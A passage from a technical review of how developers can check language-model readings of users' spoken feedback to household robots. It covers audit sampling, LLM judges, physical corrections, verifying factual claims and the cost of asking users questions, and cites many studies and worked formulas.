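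An auditor checking a single household has to review a large share of its data. At five corrections a day, the robot hears 150 remarks in a month. If the model misreads three of them, the auditor has to check 95 of the 150 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misreading. A company with thousands of robots could instead draw 149 remarks from all of them, but a low average error rate across homes is weak evidence that the model reads any particular user correctly. Ren and colleagues needed 14 to 36 seconds to label a case, and at that pace checking 149 remarks would take only 35 to 90 minutes.

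Developers will want to check the results as new remarks arrive. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a team that checks every day and stops when the numbers look good will be too optimistic. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid however often the team checks. The method also uses language models as judges to reduce the number of human labels. In its tests, the intervals stayed valid even when the judges were biased or made the same mistakes as each other, because validity depends on the random human audits.

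### Sampling the doubtful readings

An auditor who samples readings at random spends most of her time on correct ones. She would find more errors by checking readings where confidence is low, where paraphrases disagree, or where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as those about hot liquids. But errors are more common among these readings, so their error rate doesn't apply to the rest.

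*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much a scorer's measured accuracy can depend on the sample used to check it. An automatic scorer flagged chatbot answers that made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Under one type of prompt, 67 percent of its flags were right in a sample weighted toward hard cases, compared with 96 percent in a representative sample. The 96 percent figure is based on only 24 flags, and the reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, not from people.

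Some teams check labels with both a model and human reviewers and keep the results separate. For *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 5 checked 207 segments of robot data for objects that might be mislabeled. The researchers used its results only to find cases for inspection. They also reviewed 50 random segments themselves and agreed with the label in 48. That is a disagreement rate of 4 percent, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent.

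A sample can favour doubtful cases and still give an overall estimate if the developers know how likely each reading was to be chosen. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 readings have high confidence and 200 have low confidence. The auditor checks 50 random readings from the first group and finds 1 error, then checks 150 from the second and finds 45. The raw error rate in her sample is 23 percent. Weighting each group by its real size gives

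0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

Had she checked only the low-confidence group, she would have missed an estimated 16 confident misreadings, which QuickLAP would apply almost in full.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this weighted estimate is unbiased if the sampling within each group is random, even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. They tested it on GPT-5.5's answers to a large multiple-choice exam, of which 80.54 percent were correct. With 200 human labels, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. By the standard formula, plain random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only a little when labels were divided by group size, and was worse than no grouping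 when they were divided equally.

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) give every item its own chance of selection, which is higher when the model's confidence suggests an error. In the simplest version of their estimate, each error the auditor finds counts as one divided by that chance, so a misreading with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts as 20. Weighting can't correct for readings that had no chance of selection. An auditor who picks whatever looks suspicious has no known chances to divide by, so her findings are useful for correcting misreadings but not for estimating an error rate.

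### When another model does the checking

Developers may want a second language model to review every reading and people to review only the judge. Choi and colleagues calculate when this saves human work. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones, and accepts a share q overall, then

true accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α)

People still have to label enough cases to measure s and α. When s and α are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the result. A judge that accepts every reading is 90 percent accurate when 90 percent of readings are right, but its verdicts don't help developers distinguish right readings from wrong ones.

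On the exam questions, only 6 of the 56 pairings of a model with a judge would have saved human labels, even under idealised assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. On questions with images, no pairing would have saved any.

In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two language models label errors in reasoning about audio. People review the cases where the models disagree and only a sample of those where they fully agree. For robot feedback, this would focus reviewers on ambiguous remarks, but the sample has to be large enough to reveal mistakes that both models share.

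### Ten users with paralysis

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) provides the most direct example of people reviewing a language model's readings of feedback to a robot. The researchers worked with ten adults who had limited use of their arms because of paralysis from causes such as stroke or spinal cord injury. Even giving feedback can tire such users.

The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user in a wheelchair. They gave their preferences about how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. Each participant tried all three ways of giving preferences, in varying order.

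| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose settings for seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two configurations, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |
| Natural language | Commented freely, by voice or in writing | 6 min 16 s |

The comments ran from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. On the NASA-TLX, a standard measure of workload, participants rated natural language as less demanding than pairwise comparison on every scale. Compared with the settings questionnaire, they found natural language less demanding mentally and physically and felt they had done better, though it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Without that participant,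 both averages fell below those for the settings questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant but report no significance test, and with ten participants the small differences from the settings questionnaire are uncertain.

For each phase of the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, then sorted the user's background and comments into categories from occupational therapy before writing down beliefs about what the user wanted. A belief might set the robot's distance to "medium" by default and "high" when it approaches the user's side, with a reason taken from her feedback. Gemini then turned the beliefs into three decision trees, for speed, announcements and distance, each made up of yes-or-no questions that lead to a setting.

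The system ran this process ten times for each user. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, scored each tree from 1 to 5 on whether every question tested a single condition, whether the yes and no branches were distinct, and whether every path ended in a valid setting. The system kept the set of trees with the highest total. If none of the ten sets had a perfect score, it would stop and request human review.

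This review rule checks only a tree's form. The researchers instructed GPT-5.1 to ignore the clinical logic, so a well-formed tree that kept the robot away from the wrong thing would get full marks. To test the judge, they planted structural faults in 360 trees, and it scored them with 96.94 percent accuracy. That figure doesn't show whether it could recognise when a user had been misunderstood. Comparing the meaning of the ten runs might have revealed some misunderstandings, but the system used the runs only to find the best-formed trees.

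### What the reviews covered

Two experts traced the ten participants' 42 beliefs to the decision trees and found all of them represented correctly. Three occupational therapists rated Gemini's reasoning and the finished trees, and the users rated the trees made from their own comments.

| What could go wrong | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The belief doesn't follow from the user's words | Three therapists | All three ratings within one point of each other in 93.3% of cases |
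| The tree doesn't match the belief | Two experts | 42 of 42 correct |
| The tree is badly formed | GPT-5.1 | 96.94% accuracy on planted faults |
| The tree is unsafe or ignores stated preferences | The same three therapists | All three ratings within one point in 90.0% of cases |
| The tree isn't what the user wants | The ten users | Mostly favourable ratings |

Finding no errors in 42 cases doesn't mean the error rate is zero. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is

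1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%

This treats the beliefs as independent, but each user contributed about four, and one odd comment could affect several of them. Counting users instead of beliefs gives zero out of ten with a faulty rule, which is compatible with up to 26 percent of users having at least one.

The 42 correct cases also concern only the step from belief to rule, so all 42 could have passed even if every belief had been wrong. Suppose the user said "Not so close!" because she was worried about her laptop, but Gemini took it as a wish for personal space. If Gemini had then written a tree that kept the robot away from her, the experts would have marked it correct.

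The therapists came closer to checking the beliefs themselves, because they rated, among other things, whether the reasoning was grounded in the user's own feedback. But the 93.3 percent measures how similar their ratings were, not how often Gemini was right, so three poor ratings would also count as agreement. The therapists' written criticisms were minor, such as Gemini labelling a feature of the robot as part of the environment.

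The users knew what they had meant, and they largely agreed that the settings suited them. However, the study didn't deliberately include wrong trees among the right ones, so it doesn't show how many errors the users would have noticed, and people often approve wrong statements about their own wishes. The robot also never ran the trees. Even so, Shankar and colleagues show that this kind of review is practical when a robot learns between sessions, because no one has to wait in the middle of a task while the therapists read.

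### Auditors who disagree or miss errors

In *ES-Trace* (2026), two people independently scored 80 document-question pairs without seeing the language model's scores, and they gave the same score 79 percent of the time. If auditors of robot feedback also disagreed 21 percent of the time, much of the measured error rate could come from the auditors.

Suppose 2 percent of readings are wrong, and an auditor catches 80 percent of those but also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. She'll report an error rate of 6.5 percent, and most of the errors she reports will be false alarms. The correction for an imperfect judge works here too, if the developers know how often she catches wrong readings and how often she rejects correct ones.

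*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives the model's task to a second pair of people who had no part in setting the reference answers. Errors that these people also make probably come from the task, while the model's other errors probably come from the model itself. If the second pair also misreads "Not so close!" as being about the user, better prompting is unlikely to help, and the robot should have asked her what she meant.

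Missed errors are harder to deal with because they leave no trace. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for financial audits, notes that evaluating a sample covers whether it contains a proportionate share of the errors, not what the auditor does with them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. An auditor who caught a third of errors would have to check 448 readings instead of 149 to have the same 95 percent chance of reporting at least one.

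Auditors may miss more misreadings when misreadings are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images had one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, not to their becoming worse at seeing it. Checking a person's sentence against the model's reading of it is a different task, but auditors may start approving readings out of habit, as users who keep hearing correct readbacks do. Tiredness adds to the problem, so shorter sessions are sensible, but they don't address the rarity of errors.

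Planting known misreadings among the audited cases can help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one real trial in ten had a T. Students found more of the Ts in real trials when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always had a T and pointed it out afterwards. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the extra trials, so planted errors that all name the wrong object may do little to help reviewers catch errors of scope. The planted cases also let developers estimate what share of misreadings an auditor catches, which they need to correct the error rate she reports.

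### Privacy

An audit file with enough detail to be useful also intrudes on the user's privacy. To decide what "close" meant, a stranger may have to watch a video of the user's desk that shows her laptop screen and perhaps her family. The system for people with paralysis also takes the user's diagnosis and mobility aids as input, and an auditor would need some of this information to judge the system's reasoning.

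To protect users' privacy, developers can replace the video with a list of objects and their positions, remove names, and let users keep some remarks out of the audit. But if the object list comes from the robot's own camera software and omits the laptop, the auditor will make the same mistake as the model. And if users withhold their most personal remarks, the sample no longer represents everything the robot learns from.

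### Words without the intention

Even a careful auditor with the full recording sees only what the user said and did. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can differ from what a person meant to express. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post.

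Agreement with the writers was poor. Scores for individual emotions ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models did better than the human readers for most emotions, and readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did better than those who didn't. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) found a similar gap with models trained on observers' labels. These models could not predict how calm or excited speakers said they felt, but they were fairly good at predicting how positive speakers felt when the subject mattered to them personally.

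Emotions are probably harder to judge than which of two objects a person wants protected, so these scores don't predict an auditor's accuracy. Still, like an engineer labeling a calibration set, an auditor who finds no misreadings in a sample of 149 may just be making the same assumptions as the model. Developers could check by asking the speakers what they meant in a random part of each sample, on the same day, while they still remember.

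## Checking a reading against the person's actions and the facts

Paraphrases and audits start from the user's words, so they can't help much when those words are wrong. A user may say "table" when she means the laptop, or tell the robot that a full cup is empty. She may also care about something the robot's reward doesn't contain. The way she moves the robot's arm and what the robot can observe in the room can both expose these problems before the robot learns from her feedback.

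### Pushes that no known feature explains

When a user pushes a robot arm, the learning rule credits the push to whichever known features it changed. If the reward has no feature for the laptop, a push meant to protect the laptop changes the weight on some other feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way to detect this. Like most learning methods, this one looks for the weights that best explain a push, but it also estimates how well the known features can explain it, and treats a poor fit as a sign that a feature is missing.

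They assume that people tend to choose pushes with a low cost:

probability of a push ∝ e^(−β × cost)

The cost is low when the resulting path suits the user and the push takes little effort. If β is zero, every push is equally likely, as though she were pushing at random. If β is large, she nearly always picks one of the best. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push:

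β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is her push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number of directions in which a push can vary is k, and the weight on effort is λ. If she pushed much harder than she needed to for that change in the known features, β is small, and she was probably trying to change something else.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, with k = 3 and λ = 1. The user shoves the arm 10 units sideways, away from her laptop, and happens to press it down by 2. Her push has a squared size of 104. Pressing straight down by 2 would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 4. The difference is 100, so β is 3/200, or 0.015. If she had wanted the cup lower, she might have pressed down by 10 and slipped sideways by 2. The difference would then be 4 and β would be 0.375, 25 times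 higher.

These values mean little on their own, so the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and learned which values are typical of explained and unexplained ones. From this the robot computes w, the probability that a known feature explains the push, and changes each weight by

α · w · ΔΦ

where α is the learning rate and ΔΦ is the change in the feature. When w is close to 1, this is ordinary learning from a push. When w is close to 0, the weights stay as they were.

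For full demonstrations, the method compares 19 combinations of weights at nine levels of β. Twelve people guided a real arm that carried a cup past a laptop. When they protected the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, the method assigned high confidence to the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they protected their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the method correctly assigned low confidence to every combination.

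The method failed when the person started in a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people cared about the laptop, which reverses the misreading in the coffee example. So a push can't show what "Not so close!" refers to if it increases the cup's distance from the person and the laptop by the same amount, as the user's push did in the original example.

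In a separate study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it worked. In two of the four tasks, the reward lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, the new method came closer to the intended behaviour than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001), and in the other two it did no worse. Participants also reported less unwanted learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find that the robot understood them any better (p = 0.46). That makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't help it learn what the person meant.

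Bobu and colleagues also note that a robot with many features can nearly always find one that fits a single push, so it needs varied examples to detect that one is missing. They add that the method can't tell whether a feature is missing or the person doesn't push the way the formula assumes.

### Comparing the push with the reading

None of these experiments involved language, but a feedback system could apply the same test to the feature a language model picks. If the model takes "Not so close!" to mean too close to the user, but her push was a very inefficient way to move the cup away from her, the system should hold off on using that reading.

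Before the update, a program could run a simpler test by checking whether the person's push and the language model's reading point in opposite directions. Suppose the person moves the cup away from the laptop and toward herself, which lowers the cup's clearance from her by 0.2, while GPT-4o returns a shift of +1.0 in the weight on that clearance, with a confidence of 0.9. QuickLAP combines the two signals, but at that confidence the reading outweighs the push, and the weight still rises by 0.99.

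A conflict between a person's words and actions doesn't show which is wrong. One QuickLAP driver steered toward an obstacle while telling the car to stay away from it, and the words were right. The system should therefore ask the person about a conflict instead of automatically trusting the action.

### Using a demonstration to complete a vague remark

Masked IRL uses the person's movement earlier, when it forms the reading. GPT-5 uses the demonstration to fill in what a vague instruction leaves out, and GPT-4o then marks which numbers in the scene description matter.

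To test this, Hwang and colleagues took six simple preferences, each about one object, and left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The completed instructions included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 of GPT-4o's marks. Precision is the share of marked numbers that were important, recall is the share of important numbers that it marked, and F1 combines the two.

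| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Vague, completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

The demonstrations closed about half the gap in F1 between vague and clear instructions. But recall fell slightly, perhaps because a wrong completion can leave out the object the person cared about.

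GPT-5 also gave little warning when it was wrong. It could return more than one completion but averaged 1.12, so at most about 12 percent of its responses contained a second one. Nearly 24 percent of responses missed the right instruction, so at least about half of those misses contained a single completion. A system that asked the user only when GPT-5 returned several completions would not catch them. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding an explicit estimate of uncertainty and using human feedback to refine the masks.

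The completed instructions did improve learning. On new preferences, Masked IRL trained on the completed instructions chose the better of two paths 21.4 percent more often than a standard method trained on the original, vague instructions. The difference also includes the benefit of the masks, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions.

With clear instructions, the standard method needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to perform equally well. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, GPT-4o's masks cut the average shortfall from the best available path by 44.8 percent, and perfect masks cut it by 59.4 percent. These results show that masks help a robot learn from clear language, but they don't measure how well a movement clarifies vague language.

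### When movements leave something out

A demonstration can also mislead by omission. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and moves past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from this whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does.

Their system looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after this explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered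 it by 0.016. Watching the robot was no better than no guidance (p = .966), another reason not to rely on a preview alone.

The gain was small, and the researchers made sure the explanation always named the right feature. They had also told participants what to care about, so the study doesn't show how people answer when the robot asks about something they are indifferent to.

Users could also show which object matters by moving it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves objects, so only the moved object can explain the correction. If a user slides her laptop away from the cup's path, the robot has no reason to think she was protecting herself rather than the laptop.

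If the robot has no feature for the laptop, she still has to teach it one. The same paper describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person guides the arm along a few short paths that start over the laptop and move away from it. A neural network learns the new feature from these paths. This takes more effort than a sentence, but it doesn't depend on a language model to define the feature.

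### Corrections that are wrong about the scene

People also give corrections that are factually wrong. A user may say that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2 when she moved it elsewhere yesterday. Even if the language model interprets her sentence correctly, the robot will learn something false.

*Knowing When to Yield* presents a method for such cases called GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration). It treats a correction as a claim that the robot's observations may confirm, contradict or leave unknown. The robot accepts confirmed claims and rejects contradicted ones. For unknown claims, it can accept, reject, look for itself or ask the user, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. If π is the probability that the claim is true, then

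loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true claim

In the paper's example, the penalty is 1 for either mistake, 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The robot has no evidence about whether the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, so it sets π to 0.5 and goes to look. The cabinet is closed, so the robot can't yet tell whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the cabinet, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. It doesn't conclude anything about other cabinets. Before it looked, it treated the lack of evidence as "unknown", not "false".

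The first row below is this example, and the other two have the same costs but different probabilities. In all three, we assume that looking or asking always gives the right answer.

| Probability that the claim is true | Accept | Reject | Look | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Look |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Reject |

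The researchers tested GAVA in a text-only simulation of household tasks. At each of 162 points in the tasks, they inserted one true and one false correction about an object's location, each in three wordings, for 972 in total. GAVA judged all of them correctly, but so did a robot that always looked, because the simulation lists everything in an opened container. Accepting every correction was right half the time. When the researchers stopped GAVA from treating an object's absence from a complete list as evidence, it could no longer reject any false correction.

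Looking takes time, so another version estimated π from where objects had been in past games. This reduced the combined penalty for actions, questions and mistakes in both sets of tests. However, this version made 4 wrong decisions in the first set of 340 trials, where the version with π fixed at 0.5 had made none. It made 4 more in the second set of 308 trials, where a robot that relied on the same estimates but never looked or asked made 32. The evidence that GAVA outperformed a robot that could ask but not look was inconclusive.

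Every method completed every task, even after wrong decisions, so the success rate wouldn't have revealed the errors.

The experiment used no language model to read the corrections, no camera and no human participants. GAVA received each claim in a standard form, which skips the step where misreadings occur. If a language model turned "cabinet 2" into "cabinet 3", the robot would look in the wrong cabinet, find no saltshaker and reject a correction that was right. The robot should therefore report what it checked, such as "I looked in cabinet 3 and the saltshaker isn't there", so that the user can see what went wrong.

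### Overruling a user who is right

A robot that tests feedback against its own beliefs can reject good feedback. This fault is stubbornness, the opposite of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's uncritical agreement with false claims. GAVA's expected-loss rule allows some stubbornness. In the last row of the table, the robot rejects an unlikely claim without looking or asking, so it overrules a user who keeps her saltshaker somewhere odd because other people don't keep theirs there.

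Looking doesn't remove the problem if the robot's vision is imperfect. Suppose the user is right about locations 90 percent of the time, and the camera overlooks an object that is there 10 percent of the time but never reports one that isn't. After the camera finds nothing, the chance that she is right is still

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

so the robot should look again or ask her.

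The risk is greater with preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that assists people might discard corrections it can't explain and carry on. That keeps the robot from learning something false, but it ignores the user exactly when she wants something the designers didn't foresee. They also suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification, which suits this case better.

Language models bias readings of feedback toward common preferences. In simulation, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 keep only the features a typical human would consider necessary. If it drops a feature that matters only to one user, the robot will never ask that user about it. FLEX has the same weakness with unusual preferences, such as wanting the coffee right beside the laptop.

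The robot therefore has to separate claims of fact from preferences. "The saltshaker is in cabinet 2" is true or false whatever the user wants, and the robot can check it. "Keep the coffee next to my laptop" expresses a preference, so no observation of the room can refute it. The user's movements and past choices are evidence of what she prefers, but if they conflict with what she says when asked directly, the robot should follow her answer.

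| Feedback | What the robot can check | If the evidence disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "The saltshaker is in cabinet 2" | The contents of the cabinet | Tell her what it found and ask |
| "Not so close!" | Which object her push protected | Ask which object she meant |
| "Keep the coffee next to my laptop" | Whether it understood the sentence | Confirm the reading, then learn it |
| "Keep it away from my laptop, the cup has no lid" | Whether the cup has a lid | Mention the lid and ask if she still wants the rule |

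The last remark combines a preference with a reason. If the cup does have a lid, her reason is wrong, but she may still want the coffee kept away. A robot that rejected the whole remark would treat a factual error as proof that she doesn't want what she asked for.

For an unusual preference, a low probability should make the robot doubt its reading and check with the user. GAVA's formula can produce this behaviour, but only with suitable penalties. The robot can't verify a preference by looking, so it can only accept, reject or ask. If it puts the probability of the preference at 0.05 and the penalty for asking is 0.25, it will ask only if the penalty for wrongly rejecting the preference is more than 0.25/0.05, or 5. With the example's penalty of 1, it would reject the preference without asking.

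Preferences also change, a problem Bobu and colleagues leave to future work. A robot might have stored a note that a user likes her coffee far from the laptop, and today she asks for it close by. The old note is a reason to ask whether she has changed her mind or wants this just once, but it isn't evidence that she is wrong.

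## Combining the checks when the user's attention is limited

No single check catches every misreading, so a developer will want to use several. But most of them rely on the same user, who is cooking or working while the robot moves, so the developer has to decide which of the model's readings of her feedback are worth her attention.

### What each check costs

The table compares the four checks. An M marks a measured value or simple arithmetic on measured values, and everything else is an estimate. The measurements come from different tasks, so they show roughly how much effort each check takes but can't be used to rank them by accuracy.

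| | Readback of every remark | Calibrated questions | Consistency check | Spot audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's time per remark | About 7 s | 1 to 4 s on average | 0.6 s on average | None |
| Set-up labour | Writing the sentence patterns | 1.5 to 4 hours to label 400 cases (M) | Labelling past remarks to set a threshold | Writing a review guide, then 35 to 90 minutes per 149 readings |
| Computation per remark | None, or one model call | Two model calls | 21 model calls | None |
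| Added delay | About 7 s | About 5 s when the robot asks (M) | 0.4 to 1.5 s if the calls run in parallel | None, but errors surface hours or days later |
| Misreadings caught | 45 to 76% (M) | 59 to 66% (M) | 40% | 15% |
| Misreadings missed | 24 to 55% (M) | 34 to 41% (M) | 60% | 85% |

The readback rates come from the software requests that Hossain and colleagues tested. For calibrated questions, the catch rate is the share of KnowNo's wrong plans that help removed. In the kitchen, for example, help cut wrong plans from 38 to 13 percent, a catch rate of about two-thirds. The user's time is about five seconds for a short question and answer, multiplied by KnowNo's help rates of 18 to 79 percent. The consistency check's catch rate is the invented one from the earlier example. The audit figures assume that a reviewer checks 149 of every 1,000 readings and recognises every error.

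If a user corrects her robot five times a day, reading back every correction takes about 35 seconds a day. At home, that time is a weak argument against asking, but interrupting her has other drawbacks.

### What an interruption costs

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words. A robot had to bring the right pen to the station, and it sometimes asked on the way where they were going. The exchange took about five seconds. Participants recalled about 75 percent of the words whether or not the robot asked, but they rated the robot less helpful when it did. "What station are you going to?" distracted them significantly more than no question, while yes-or-no questions did not. This favours asking "Farther from the laptop?" over "What did you mean?"

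The experiment may overstate how much people resent questions. An operator secretly controlled the robot and had it fetch the right pen whatever the participant answered, so participants never saw the question help. The trial without a question also came first every time.

The evidence on when to ask is mixed. Mannem and colleagues found no significant difference between questions at the start of the walk and questions in the middle. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which people working at a computer were slower, more error-prone and more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task than at natural breaks. A robot can often keep its old weights until a natural break, such as when the cup is on the table, and ask then.

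Never asking also has drawbacks. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked the objects it detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never alerted them. In another, it alerted them whenever it moved too little or stopped covering new ground. In the third, a policy trained on simulated missions chose when to alert them, mostly when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and human help was likely to work.

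| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest without alerts, and participants said that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly. Similarly, if a robot never checks its readings of feedback with the user, she may have to watch for misreadings herself.

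The cost of a question also varies from person to person. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a robot that feeds people and has six ways to pick up a piece of food. To estimate what its questions cost, they had 106 people answer robot questions while doing other tasks. They then trained a model to predict workload from the type of question, the distraction and the recent questions. The robot asks when

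possible loss from acting alone > w × predicted workload

The possible loss is an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one, so it grows when the robot knows little about a food. The constant w sets how much the user's workload counts.

In a trial with 19 people, this robot was 26 percent more successful than one that never asked, and it raised workload 47 percent less than one that always asked. It usually asked about the banana and handled the carrot and cantaloupe without asking. In one set of simulations, it asked questions about 87 percent of foods when the workload model was based on people without mobility limitations, and 33 percent when the model was based on people with such limitations and therapists imitating them. A group average can still predict one user's workload poorly. The one trial participant with a severe mobility limitation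 reported low workload with every method, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person was used to asking for help.

People also tire of questions and answer some wrongly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searching for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12 and 17 percent of their answers contradicted the product's description.

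### When to interrupt

A simple rule weighs these costs against the benefit. The robot should interrupt when

p × H × d > c

where p is the chance that the reading is wrong, H is the harm the misreading would do, d is the chance that the question reveals it, and c is the cost of asking. All the harms and costs need a common unit, such as seconds of the user's time.

Suppose two readings each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. One changes the arm's speed. If it is wrong, the user sees the arm move too slowly and repeats herself, which takes her about 15 seconds. The other is a lasting rule about carrying hot liquid near a person, which she would give up an hour to avoid storing incorrectly.

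| | Speed setting | Hot-liquid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misreading | 10% | 10% |
| Harm | 15 s | 3,600 s |
| Chance that a readback reveals it | 60% | 60% |
| Expected benefit of asking | 0.9 s | 216 s |
| Cost of asking | 7 s | 7 s |
| Decision | Learn and carry on | Read back first |

A readback of the speed feedback would be worthwhile only if the model's interpretation had at least a 78 percent chance of being wrong. For the hot-liquid rule, a 0.3 percent chance is enough. The one-hour estimate of harm is a guess, but reading back the hot-liquid rule would be worthwhile for any harm above about two minutes.

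Harm depends on how long a misreading lasts as well as on how bad it is. The user notices a wrong speed the first time the arm moves, but a wrong rule about hot liquid may go unnoticed until someone stands in the robot's way. The chance of detection, d, matters just as much. If the readback is "Okay, I'll be careful", d is close to zero, and asking achieves almost nothing however high the stakes are. The robot then needs to give a more specific readback or show a preview before it learns the rule.

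Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of this rule for software agents. Their system estimates how well the agent would do if it acted now, and how well it would do after asking a question, averaged over the possible answers. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the burden of asking. With two possible readings and a reliable answer, the value is p × H. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also describes an assistant that asks only when the value of asking, minus the burden, is greater than the value of acting at once.

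Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In one test, a correct diagnosis earned ten points and a correctly guessed animal earned one. The method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best system that asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and burden of asking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative. The method needs no threshold, but someone still has to assign numbers to the harm of a mistake and the burden of asking.

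It also needs a good estimate of p, which Dong and colleagues get by prompting the language model for probabilities. If the model is nearly certain of a wrong reading of "Not so close!", the estimated p is close to zero and the robot doesn't ask. At a p of 0.1 percent, even asking about the hot-liquid rule has an expected benefit of about two seconds. A developer can prevent this by using the error rate found in an audit as the minimum value of p. If reviewers find that 4 percent of confident readings about hot liquids are wrong, the expected benefit is 86 seconds, and the robot asks.

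### Misreadings that pass more than one check

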